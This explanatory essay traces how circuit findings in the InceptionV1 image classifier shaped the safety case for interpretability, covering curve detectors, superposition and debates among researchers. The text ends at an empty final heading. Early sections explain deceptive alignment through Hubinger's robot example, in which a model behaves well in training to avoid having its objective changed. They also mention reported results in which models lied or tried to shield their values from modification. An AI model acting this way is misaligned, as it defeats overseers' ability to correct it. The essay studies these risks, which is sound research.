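# How circuit findings in vision models shaped the safety case for interpretability, 2020 to 2021

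## What did safety researchers want from interpretability before the circuits results?

Interpretability is research that explains what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Writers from 2019 to 2021 often used "transparency" to mean the same thing. In March 2020, a team at the AI company OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of articles arguing that people could read the internal parts of an image classifier named InceptionV1 as meaningful algorithms. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, took the articles as evidence that interpretability deserved more effort. They had placed hopes in interpretability before the articles appeared, largely because of the unusual way engineers make neural networks.

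### Programs that nobody wrote

A neural network consists of many small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple rule, commonly one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With this rule, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ has the activation max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is another adjustable number. If the inputs are 3 and 4, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is zero, the activation is 2. Swapping the two weights changes it to 5, so the weights determine what a neuron responds to.

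The neurons in an image classifier are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the colour values of the pixels, each later layer takes in activations from earlier ones, and the last layer scores each possible label, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine".

A training program, not a person, sets the weights, which start out random. The program shows the network a labelled picture, measures how wrong its scores are (the loss), and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the process with other pictures, millions of times.

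Training a neural network produces a program that no person wrote. Chris Olah, who led the Clarity team at OpenAI that produced most of the Circuits thread, emphasized this in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He explained that people do not know how to write a program that classifies images, but they can train a network to do it, and they still do not know how the network does it. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* borrows Olah's comparison with growing things. Engineers set the conditions for growth, as a gardener does, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain. Anyone who looks inside such a system finds huge tables of numbers.

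Engineers usually judge a network by its score on examples that were not in its training data. A good score shows that the network gives right answers on examples of that kind, but not how it gets them, because two quite different calculations can agree on every test example.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a simple example. A training program rewards an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and in every training maze the door happens to be red. One agent might learn to head for doors and another to head for red things, and both would score perfectly in training. In a maze with a blue door and other red objects, the second agent would competently make its way to a red object instead of the door. A tester could expose the difference by painting a door blue, but only if they had already thought of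 colour. Someone who could read the network's calculation would not need to guess in advance which situation would reveal the fault.

### Models with objectives of their own

Much of the safety interest in interpretability goes back to a worse possibility described in the same paper, that a trained network might itself be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some explicitly represented objective. A training program is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. The network it finds might sometimes search too, because searching is a good way to do the task. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, using a Greek prefix as the opposite of "meta". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described a mesa-optimizer as a model "which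 is itself doing optimization", and the mesa-objective as the objective that it actually ends up pursuing.

No programmer writes the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever objective produced good scores, which in the maze might be "reach red things." So training can go wrong in two ways. The loss may fail to capture what people want, or the mesa-objective may differ from the loss. The paper calls these the outer and inner alignment problems, respectively.

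Whether a model is an optimizer in this sense depends on the algorithm inside it, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does not search for ways to do so, because a person already did the searching when designing it. They also say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. The model in the Circuits thread was an image classifier, so studying it could at best show that people can read a trained network, and was unlikely to reveal a mesa-optimizer.

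In deceptive alignment, a model whose objective differs from the training objective behaves well in training so that it will be deployed unchanged. The paper's example is a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a nine-square grid. The training objective is to reach the top left corner, A, but the robot's own objective is to reach the top right corner, B, as many times as possible over five runs. If the robot goes to B in either of the first two runs, which are training, the training program permanently changes its objective to reaching A. After those two runs, its objective can no longer change. If the robot's model of the world includes all these facts, it can work out that going to B immediately would get it there only once, while going to A twice and then to B would get it there three times. Appearing obedient until training ends therefore serves its own objective better.

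An observer of the two training runs sees the robot go to A, as a robot with the right objective would. More tests of the same sort do not help, because a deceptive robot plans to go to A for as long as its objective might still be changed. Amodei compares testing for deceit through behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the way they answer may reveal something but nobody should rely on it.

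Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis in 2019. They thought it would require a model that has an objective extending beyond the next update to its weights, has some grasp of what training selects for, and expects the pressure of training to end at some point. Nobody knew whether training would produce such a model. The evidence has since become more concrete. Amodei reports many experiments in which models lied or deceived, though their training had steered them toward this somewhat artificially. The notes to Wiblin's December 2025 interview with the safety researcher Rohin Shah mention results from Anthropic, the company Amodei and Olah helped found, in which a model tried to protect its trained values from modification. The notes add that its training had arguably taught it to do this.

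If a model's behaviour is weak evidence, the obvious alternative is to examine its internal workings. The 2019 paper considered choosing between models by their internal workings as well as their scores, but judged that the transparency methods of the time were not good enough for this. It also warned that whoever or whatever does the checking might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

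### What Olah hoped for

Olah had studied the insides of vision models for years, first at Google and then at OpenAI, but had written little about how this would make AI safer. On 1 November 2019, Evan Hubinger described Olah's thinking in a post titled *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Hubinger based the post on long exchanges with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation and might be wrong. Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He also asked readers to credit a wider circle of people around Distill, the online journal that later carried the Circuits thread, and noted that not all of them agreed about safety. The post is therefore good evidence of what Olah thought in late 2019, but weaker evidence of what interpretability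 researchers in general thought.

It gives four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing: engineers inspect a model before release, and throw it away and start again if they find that it has learned something dangerous, a skill that the Clarity team practised by hiding a change in a network for a colleague to find.
2. Deliberate design: engineers work out why their models succeed or fail, and build the next ones from that understanding.
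3. Feedback on process: trainers reward or penalise the way a model reaches its answer as well as the answer, like a teacher who asks pupils to show their work.
4. Microscopes instead of agents: people train a model only to predict, study its insides to learn what it has picked up about the world, and do the acting themselves.

Deliberate design is the goal least related to catching a bad model. Olah describes machine learning researchers as trying many techniques on standard tests and keeping whatever raises the score. With better interpretability tools, they could learn why a model works, improve it deliberately, and foresee more of the ways it might fail.

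Olah also expected attitudes to change, and used bridges as an analogy. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile. After watching an engineer analyse the loads on a bridge, that person would find a bridge without such an analysis alarming. In 2019, it was normal for people to know nothing about what happened inside their own models. If partial understanding became normal, people might start to worry about the part that nobody understood.

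### Would understanding speed things up?

An engineer who knows why a model works can make a stronger one, which might bring dangerous systems sooner. Hubinger's post acknowledges this risk but argues that it comes with a benefit to safety. If design based on understanding can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network layouts, AI will advance faster, but the field will also move to a more careful way of building, which Olah expected to help safety a great deal. If it can't, neither change will happen. Auditing remains useful in either case.

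The commenter Raemon found this argument a little too clever. Perhaps nobody can reach general intelligence with systems they don't understand at all, and a moderate amount of understanding is enough to get there but not enough to make the result safe. This seems to be the argument's real weakness, because its two branches treat success as all or nothing. They leave out the case where interpretability helps people build somewhat stronger models but doesn't change the field's habits.

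Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably produce it too, though perhaps more slowly. On this view, transparency research adds paths to AGI that are easier to make safe. Some of them may be shorter, but if people are going to take the shortest path anyway, it is better for that path to be one of the safer ones. Hubinger admitted that nobody could say how much safer. Shah replied more generally that in most engineering, people get things that do what they want by understanding how things work, and that a story in which this backfires needs extra assumptions about exactly where the danger zone lies. Shah added that if Raemon's story were true, the sensible course might be to race through the danger zone or to work in secret, which made the story look suspect.

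Olah's own answer depended less on picturing the future. Olah thought the gap between principled design and ordinary trial and error was so wide that interpretability would benefit safety well before it benefited capabilities. Olah's best example of a capabilities gain was some work on removing checkerboard patterns from generated images, and even that was more about getting models to behave as intended than about beating a benchmark.

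Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, argued that knowing what the weights of one particular model do is good for safety, while knowing why a certain architecture or training method works mostly helps capabilities. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second. Most experiments show only whether the loss went up or down, and researchers could learn far more by looking inside the model. In InceptionV1, for instance, the neurons that detect curved surfaces in three dimensions all form in one place, so a designer who wanted a better sense of curvature might add neurons there. But while Olah's team was working this out, somebody else added a lot of layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

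Olah had also asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted steps for improving their models. The work most likely to bring people into the field was therefore also the most likely to speed up AI. Together, the comments make a fair case that interpretability was doing little for capabilities in 2019, but Olah's reassurance weakens as the tools get better. By 2025, Amodei was writing that Anthropic would try to get a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that pay for explanations. That is not quite the same as building a stronger model, but it shows how quickly the incentives can change.

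### The doubt of October 2019

In an open discussion thread in October 2019, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, complained of a wave of optimism about transparency among safety researchers. It reminded Dai of how some people had first assumed that AGI would turn out well, before thinking it through. Dai had put the same sceptical questions to several of the optimists without getting good answers, and invited someone to give better ones.

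Shah responded that people who expect AI to leap ahead suddenly, or who want a proof that a system is safe, should not expect much from interpretability. But he argued that those who expect gradual progress should want ordinary engineering practice, and tools for looking inside a system are about the first thing an engineer would ask for. Shah suspected that Olah and Hubinger would not defend interpretability on these grounds.

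"Gradual" had a particular meaning in these debates. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, summarised an account by Matthew Barnett that month in which progress is continuous if no project makes a sudden large gain over its predecessors. Continuous progress need not be slow. It lets people deal with problems as they come up, whereas a sudden jump would force them to rule out problems long beforehand. The newsletter's summariser worried that a system that improves itself step by step could fit the definition and still be very hard to control once it is in use, which also bears on Shah's reply.

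When pressed further, Shah said he was also assuming that the first failure would not be fatal, since ordinary engineering gives high but never perfect reliability. Dai answered with the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which companies keep using even though many people think they do harm. Dai's main fear was a similar outcome, in which safety work arrives too late or costs too much and competition leads to the systems being deployed anyway. Dai thought it would be far too expensive to have people read a translated network and comment on its reasoning throughout training. Shah called the social media case mainly a failure of coordination, and said that engineering practice at least lets people notice that something is wrong before a catastrophe.

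The two then turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Dai agreed that interpretability might help people notice a badly aligned system, and the original complaint had been about people who expected interpretability to solve alignment.

A third participant defended imperfect tools, arguing that if a reading of a network is wrong a small share of the time, the errors need not be adversarial. Engineers can design bridges without quantum mechanics because nothing steers a bridge toward the cases where the simpler physics fails. The participant later narrowed the claim after seeing that a model could sometimes work against its inspectors, as in deceptive alignment.

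Shah's conditions rested on a broader optimism. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Bergal (2019) reported that Shah put the chance of AI systems being safe without additional intervention at 90 per cent, largely because development would be gradual and researchers would fix faults along the way. In the 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, kept much of this view. Shah still expected people to see problems coming, but saw some remaining risk at the point where AI systems become strong enough to take over. Wiblin objected that success with present systems is weak evidence about superhuman ones. Neither exchange settles the matter, because the claim that progress will be gradual is a forecast.

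### What nobody could yet point to

Everything on Olah's list depended on people being able to understand a large network. Hubinger's post describes Olah's belief that this is possible as one of the biggest differences between him and much of the safety community. Olah thought that people could in effect translate a network back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), but it would be faithful to the network. Much other interpretability work tried only to approximate what a network does in particular cases. Olah was confident because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so he thought that enough effort, up to inspecting every neuron, would make them fully understandable. The post offers little evidence that an outsider could check.

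Views in the discussion underneath depended heavily on personal experience. Ben Pace, another commenter, observed that Olah had made progress on understanding networks and saw no reason why it should stop, while the researcher Jessica Taylor had tried and made little. Olah agreed that this was fair, recalled several years of false starts, and said that the beauty of the subject motivated him more than optimism did.

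Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post after the first circuits articles had appeared, accepted the first three uses as good reasons to work on interpretability and was less convinced by microscopes. Filan thought the strongest objection had always been doubt about whether anyone can understand powerful systems. A reader of the post would have had to trust the optimists on this point. Image classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but Filan argued that one cannot reason about them with much confidence without knowing how a network builds a concept out of its parts.

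Dai, who also commented on this post, asked what exactly "faithful" meant and whether someone could test the idea by translating a toy network of perhaps a hundred neurons back into code. Gabriel Goh, a member of the Clarity team, answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy, and that the team had no interest in readable approximations. Goh said they were already attempting the test on "a fairly sophisticated vision model" and were making progress.

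## What did researchers find inside the InceptionV1 vision model?

The Clarity team studied InceptionV1, a 2014 model that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It has about 10,000 neurons, which is a lot to examine one at a time, but a group of people could conceivably do it.

Most interpretability research had looked for a simple explanation of what a whole network does. In *Zoom In*, the first article of the Circuits thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying individual neurons and even individual weights instead, for thousands of hours if necessary. They reported finding a good deal of order where they had expected a mess.

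### Three speculative claims

The article's first claim is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve at one angle or a floppy ear. A single neuron often carries a feature, but the article more generally identifies a feature with a "direction", meaning a weighted sum of the neuron activations in a layer. For example, if neuron A has an activation of 3 and neuron B an activation of 1, the direction 0.8A + 0.6B has the value 3. A single neuron is the special case in which every other neuron has a weight of zero.

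The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. A circuit is a small group of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in models trained on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues labelled all three claims "speculative" and used an example from biology to justify making them. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even if part of it might prove wrong.

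Researchers already disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. Some thought it was obvious that they do. Others argued that image classifiers rely mostly on texture, or on patterns that people cannot see, and that anyone who reported an "ear neuron" had probably misread it. In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah uses an example to show why neurons can be hard to interpret. A neuron that fires (has a high activation) for photographs of dogs' heads might really detect snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The photographs that make it fire would look much the same in each case.

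### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The team's main test case was a family of ten neurons called curve detectors, in an early layer of InceptionV1 named mixed3b. Nearly everyone accepted that image networks detect edges, while many doubted that they detect ears or faces, and curves fall between the two. Each neuron fires for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own range of angles. Together they cover the full circle of angles except for a few gaps. InceptionV1 was trained only to label pictures correctly, so the curve detectors formed as a by-product.

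Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves, all of which can also be used to study other kinds of features. One is feature visualization, in which a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation while the network's weights stay fixed. For the curve detectors, this reliably produces pictures of curves. Because the program adds only what makes the neuron fire more, the method separates the causes of the firing from things that merely tend to appear alongside them. But it shows only the most extreme stimulus, which may be a poor guide to how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs.

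The team looked at dataset examples, the ImageNet pictures that make a neuron fire. Pictures that make it fire strongly contain curves at the expected angle, while those that make it fire moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly tilted curves. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand for one of the ten neurons, without looking at its activations. His labels matched the strong activations well. The weak activations were less clear because he had marked many of those pictures as having no curve, although a closer look suggested that he had missed some faint ones. Weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, pictures with clear or imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. That is consistent with a curve detector, but the rest could include many mislabelled pictures and misfires.

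Real photographs rarely contain a clean curve on its own, so the team also drew curves, which let them vary the angle, curvature and background separately. The neurons fired only near the expected angle, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Some simple drawings pushed a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average. The experiments also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

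In another test, researchers rotated a photograph that made one curve detector fire. As it turned, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next angle began to fire. This is good evidence that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, rather than ten different things that happen to look alike.

The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. First, the team found that a curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, arranged so that a person can read off a method for detecting curves. They saw no sign of a second method, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. Second, they found that later layers use the curve detectors in neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, where one would expect curves to be useful. Third, they set weights by hand to test whether the method they had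 described would produce a working detector.

Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to its own range of angles, and that any other trigger must be rare or weak. Their evidence for what the neurons mostly do is very thorough, but it does not rule out a rare second trigger, which would matter to someone inspecting a network for a hidden fault.

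### How a grid of weights describes a curve

InceptionV1 is a convolutional neural network (the "CNN" in Olah's title), which means it applies each neuron with the same weights at many positions across the image. A detector for small curves therefore produces a map of where they are. In the next layer, a detector for larger curves takes in a five-by-five patch of this map and has one weight for each position.

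Here is an invented example. Suppose that the early neuron fires for small arches and the later neuron for a larger, shallow arch, and that these are the 25 weights from one to the other:

```
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   2   3   2   0
 2   0  -1   0   2
-1  -1  -1  -1  -1
 0   0   0   0   0
```

Suppose also that the early neuron has an activation of 1 wherever there is a small arch and 0 everywhere else, and that the adjustable number b is −4. If five small arches lie along the line of the large one, at the positions with weights 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2, the sum is 11 − 4 = 7 and the later neuron fires. If the middle three arches are moved down to the fourth row, so that the five follow a dip, the sum becomes 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 2 − 4 = −3. The network replaces negative sums with zero, so the later neuron does not fire.

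The positive numbers in the grid trace the arch. Olah and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real weights, with a curve of strong positive values surrounded by values that were slightly negative or close to zero. They interpreted it as a check for "tangent curves", in which the later neuron activates more strongly when a small curve touches the large curve at any point along it and has a similar angle there.

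The weights from early detectors for the opposite angle are negative along the same line. In the invented example, a second early neuron that fires for small dips might have weights of −2, −2, −3, −2 and −2 at the five positions on the arch. Five dips there would bring the sum down to −15. The negative weights help the later neuron distinguish a real arch from a busy texture containing many different shapes. When an early and a later detector differ only slightly in angle, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two line up better. The whole pattern of weights also rotates from one later detector to the next.

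This is visible only to someone who knows what the two neurons respond to. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this is why researchers often look at the weights in a network's first layer, where the inputs are the colours of pixels, but almost never at the weights further in. He compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which make sense only to a reader who knows what the variables store.

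The published grids are slightly simplified. In this part of InceptionV1, an intermediate step reduces the early layer's output to fewer values before the five-by-five step. The team multiplied the weights of the two steps together, which ignores one point where the network replaces negative values with zero.

### Building the detectors by hand

A plausible reading of the weights may still be wrong, because people can see patterns that aren't there. A harder test is to build a curve detector from the explanation alone. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, January 2021) reported the result. Olah had made the artificial network, and Cammarata expanded it for the article.

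The researchers started with a network whose weights were all zero and wrote in the ones their explanation called for. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, and Olah said in 2021 that it was probably the largest one his team had carefully understood.

The hand-made network follows the same steps as the original. Edge detectors feed into rough line detectors, which feed into proper line detectors and small curve detectors. Both of these feed into the full curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights run along the shape that the next neuron responds to, as in the arch example.

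The team drew curves with a range of radii and angles and measured how the artificial neurons and InceptionV1's own curve detectors responded. The responses were similar across the range. However, InceptionV1's detectors respond to a curve more or less regardless of its colour, brightness or texture, and the artificial neurons were not robust to these changes.

So the explanation covered the core of the method but not everything that makes it work on ordinary photographs. Olah told 80,000 Hours that one can replace part of a network with a hand-written imitation, but a replacement that handles colour and texture less well would probably not meet Goh's 2019 standard of no loss of accuracy. The result is still impressive, because a wrong account of the weights would be very unlikely to produce a working curve detector.

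Researchers could understand the circuit's 50,000 weights in this way only because the circuit repeats itself. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe many families of neurons that are transformed copies of one another, which they call equivariance. Mathematically, f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x). For the curve detectors, x is an image, f(x) is the list of ten activations and g is a tenth of a full turn. Applying g to the image rotates it, and applying g to the list moves each activation one place along. The equation means that rotating the image gives the same activations as shifting the original list, which is only approximately true for the real neurons.

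The weights have the same symmetry. In an idealised case, 100 grids of weights connect ten early curve detectors to ten later ones. If only the angle between the two detectors matters, ten grids are enough to describe all 100, because the rest are rotated copies. The line and edge detectors lower down also come in rotated families. Over the whole circuit, the symmetry reduced the amount that people had to understand by a factor of about 50. The equivariance article compares this to discovering that a programmer has pasted the same function into a program repeatedly, so a reader who notices only has to work it out once.

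The shortcut works only after somebody has found the families, which took the team long study of the neurons. The members of a family are also not exact copies. One may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which a person who studied only the others would miss.

The team also knew it might be fooling itself, so it trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. The network classified images very poorly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned its own families of detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur, much like the ones in InceptionV1. The design forced the copies to exist but did not specify what they should detect, so the prediction that similar families would appear could have failed.

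### Dogs' heads and blurred backgrounds

Curves are a fairly easy case because they are close to the pixels and simple to draw. Deeper in the network, the team found circuits for features more complex than textures or lines. The best example involves dogs. ImageNet includes about a hundred dog breeds, and many of InceptionV1's neurons respond to parts of dogs.

Over several layers, one chain of neurons builds up a detector for dogs' heads that face left, and a mirror-image chain does the same for heads that face right. Negative weights connect the two chains, so evidence for one direction counts against the other. A later neuron receives positive input from both chains and fires for a head facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because training could have produced something much cruder, such as a neuron that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also noted that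 some connections bypass the two chains, so the chains do not fully explain how InceptionV1 recognises dogs.

The team checked the account's prediction about the network's behaviour. According to Olah, when they removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This kind of evidence is more persuasive than a picture of what a neuron responds to, because it connects a neuron in the middle of the network to the network's final answers.

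*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that nobody had predicted. They fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background, and they help later neurons find the edges of objects. The team could explain these neurons with the same tools, which suggests that the method also works on features people don't expect.

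In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". Coverage was about 80 per cent in the first five layers, which contain just over a thousand neurons, so it must have been much lower in the rest of the network. The team spent months on the ten curve detectors but only a few minutes on some other neurons. Olah also wrote that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

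### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

Another obstacle was that some neurons had no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualization of this neuron produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of a subtle feature common to all three. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and describe them as a major challenge to their research programme.

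Researchers can interpret a weight only if they can interpret the neurons at both ends. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately. A positive weight might exist because cats' faces are evidence for cats, but also link the fronts of cars to something irrelevant as a side effect. A chain of three such neurons has 125 combinations.

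The team found one case where it could trace how unrelated features get mixed in the same neurons. A neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top, and it appears to detect nothing else. In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of forming a better car detector. Since the network already had a clean car neuron, the mixing can't be explained by cars and dogs being hard to tell apart.

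Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network hold more features than it has neurons. Another invented example shows how that could work. Neuron A fires for poodles, neuron B fires for beagles, and both fire for cars, so two neurons carry three features. A later neuron can detect the car by computing A + B − 1 and replacing negative results with zero, which gives 1 for a car and 0 for either dog alone. It will also give 1, wrongly, for a photograph of a poodle next to a beagle. If such photographs are rare, using fewer neurons may be worth the occasional mistake.

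There is a geometrical reason to expect that large layers can store many more features than they have dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features stored along these almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly.

In 2020 the team had no remedy for polysemantic neurons but hoped to find one, perhaps by "unfolding" a network into one with cleaner neurons or by training networks so that polysemantic neurons don't form. Olah also asked whether researchers had missed some features because each one was always a small part of many neurons.

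Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found additional curve detectors at angles where the known family of ten curve neurons had gaps. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. This can be written x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present, and most of the fᵢ(x) are zero for any given image. The method also found detectors that closely matched the known curve neurons.

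The autoencoder also split a neuron that the original team had described as a "double curve" detector because it responds to curves at two very different angles. The result was mainly two ordinary curve detectors, plus a leftover that still responded to both angles. When Gorton trained further autoencoders under more pressure to use few directions, the leftover shrank and the two clean detectors grew. This fits the superposition hypothesis well, although Gorton presents the results as examples and not as a systematic survey.

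*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, questions whether there are separate curve detectors at all. It uses small groups of directions in place of single directions, so that one unit can record both the presence of a curve and its angle on a continuous scale. One such unit responded to curves at every angle, and its values traced a closed loop as the curve turned. On this account, each of the ten curve detector neurons responds to one section of the loop, and Gorton's autoencoder divided the same loop into more, narrower sections.

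Fel and colleagues broke the loop down into components that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn. These accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation respectively, so the loop is not a plain circle. The twice-per-turn component has the same value for an angle and its opposite, which would explain why some families of neurons repeat after half a turn.

The seven kinds of evidence still hold, since the ten neurons do respond to curves at the angles that the team reported. But *Zoom In* identified features with directions, and in this case, the best-studied one of all, a single direction seems to be too small a unit. The newer picture is itself a hypothesis about how networks store information, with some support outside InceptionV1. On a later vision model called DINOv3, Fel and colleagues could describe the activations in fewer bits with groups of directions than with single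 ones.

### Do other networks learn the same things?

Universality was the claim with the least evidence. Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal" and said they had not yet done enough work comparing models. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other image networks, including AlexNet and a ResNet, and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

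Other researchers had already shown that different networks develop neurons with highly correlated activations. The team considered this suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the networks had learned the same features, because detectors for different features can fire for many of the same images. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would both respond to many pictures of dogs. Stronger evidence would require carefully characterising several features, finding them in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

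*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports matching neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all about 30 per cent of the way through the network. In three networks besides InceptionV1, the weights also combined the same two components, one for fine detail and one for smooth areas, in the same arrangement. This is evidence that the networks share a circuit as well as a feature, but it covers only one family of neurons in the early layers of image classifiers.

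Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that different networks were "literally learning the same weights", a stronger claim than the published comparisons could support. His 2020 slides mention a possible exception in some models trained to play Atari games, which seemed largely not to learn meaningful features.

The team thought the study of circuits could continue even if universality proved false, but with a different purpose. If the claim is true in its strongest form, researchers can draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on one model after another. If it is mostly false, they will have to pick a few models that matter a great deal to society, study each from scratch, and hope that nobody replaces them the following year.

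## Do the findings show that trained networks can be understood in principle?

The curve detectors are ten neurons in one model. Safety researchers cared about a much bigger claim, that people with enough patience could translate an entire trained network into a form they can read. The claim is about what is possible in principle, so it would still hold if the translation took a thousand people ten years, provided the result was readable and correct.

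### From one circuit to a whole network

Spelled out, the inference from the circuits findings goes roughly like this:

1. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to one thing that a person can name. The evidence is very strong for the curve detectors and decent for a good many other neurons.
2. The weights between such neurons form an algorithm that a person can read correctly. The hand-built curve detectors support this well. The evidence for the dog-head circuit is thinner, although removing one of its neurons had the expected effect.
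3. The rest of InceptionV1 is similar, once somebody finds the right units to look at. In 2020 this was mostly a hope, because of the polysemantic neurons.
4. Readings of the parts add up to a correct account of the whole network. The team had no complete network on which to show this.
5. Other trained networks are like InceptionV1. The team had some anecdotal comparisons between image classifiers, and the general case rested on an argument about the world that networks learn from.

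Olah and colleagues were fairly open that they were extrapolating from circuits to whole models. They wrote that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's behaviour, and that "with sufficient effort" people could probably break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. They may be right, but *Zoom In* contains no example of anyone doing this for a complete model.

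### What would count as a translation?

Olah saw understanding a network as something like reverse compilation. A compiler turns code into machine instructions, usually losing the programmer's comments and the names of variables and functions. Reverse compilation tries to recover code that a person can follow. Any network can trivially be written out as a program, but printing InceptionV1 as a very long list of multiplications and additions wouldn't help anyone understand it. Olah's 2020 slides show a program full of lines such as `is_curve = ???` and `is_dog = ???`, and describe the job as two difficult steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights connecting them.

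Olah compared the length of the result to that of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Nobody keeps all of them in their head, but a programmer can open any file, work out what it does, and rely on other people to check the rest. This is a reasonable idea of what it would mean to understand a very large network. Such understanding would still leave plenty of safety work to do. In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Ben Pace pointed out that it is typically very hard to secure a codebase that somebody else wrote without security in mind.

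Wei Dai asked whether a "faithful" translation had to give identical outputs or only capture the important elements. An exact match looked impossible to Dai because networks calculate with continuous quantities, while code like the Linux kernel works in discrete steps. Dai also couldn't see how a looser match would work.

Gabriel Goh answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An exact match is nearly impossible because computers round decimals. The Clarity team wanted outputs that were "effectively identical", and under Goh's standard of no lost accuracy, the translators could round weights up or down and delete any weight that makes no difference. On continuous quantities, Goh thought people could understand numerical algorithms perfectly well, and gave the example of SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive points in photographs.

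Equal accuracy is a loose standard, because a network and its replacement can be equally accurate and still give different answers. If each labels 70 per cent of the test pictures correctly but they fail on entirely different pictures, they disagree about 60 per cent of the test set. A good translation has to match the network on each picture, including its mistakes, which is presumably what Goh meant by effectively identical outputs. Even this test can miss rare behaviour. If a network does something odd on one picture in a million, a test set of 50,000 pictures has only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. The translators might also have deleted the weights responsible for that behaviour, since those weights made no difference to accuracy.

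### How safety researchers read the results

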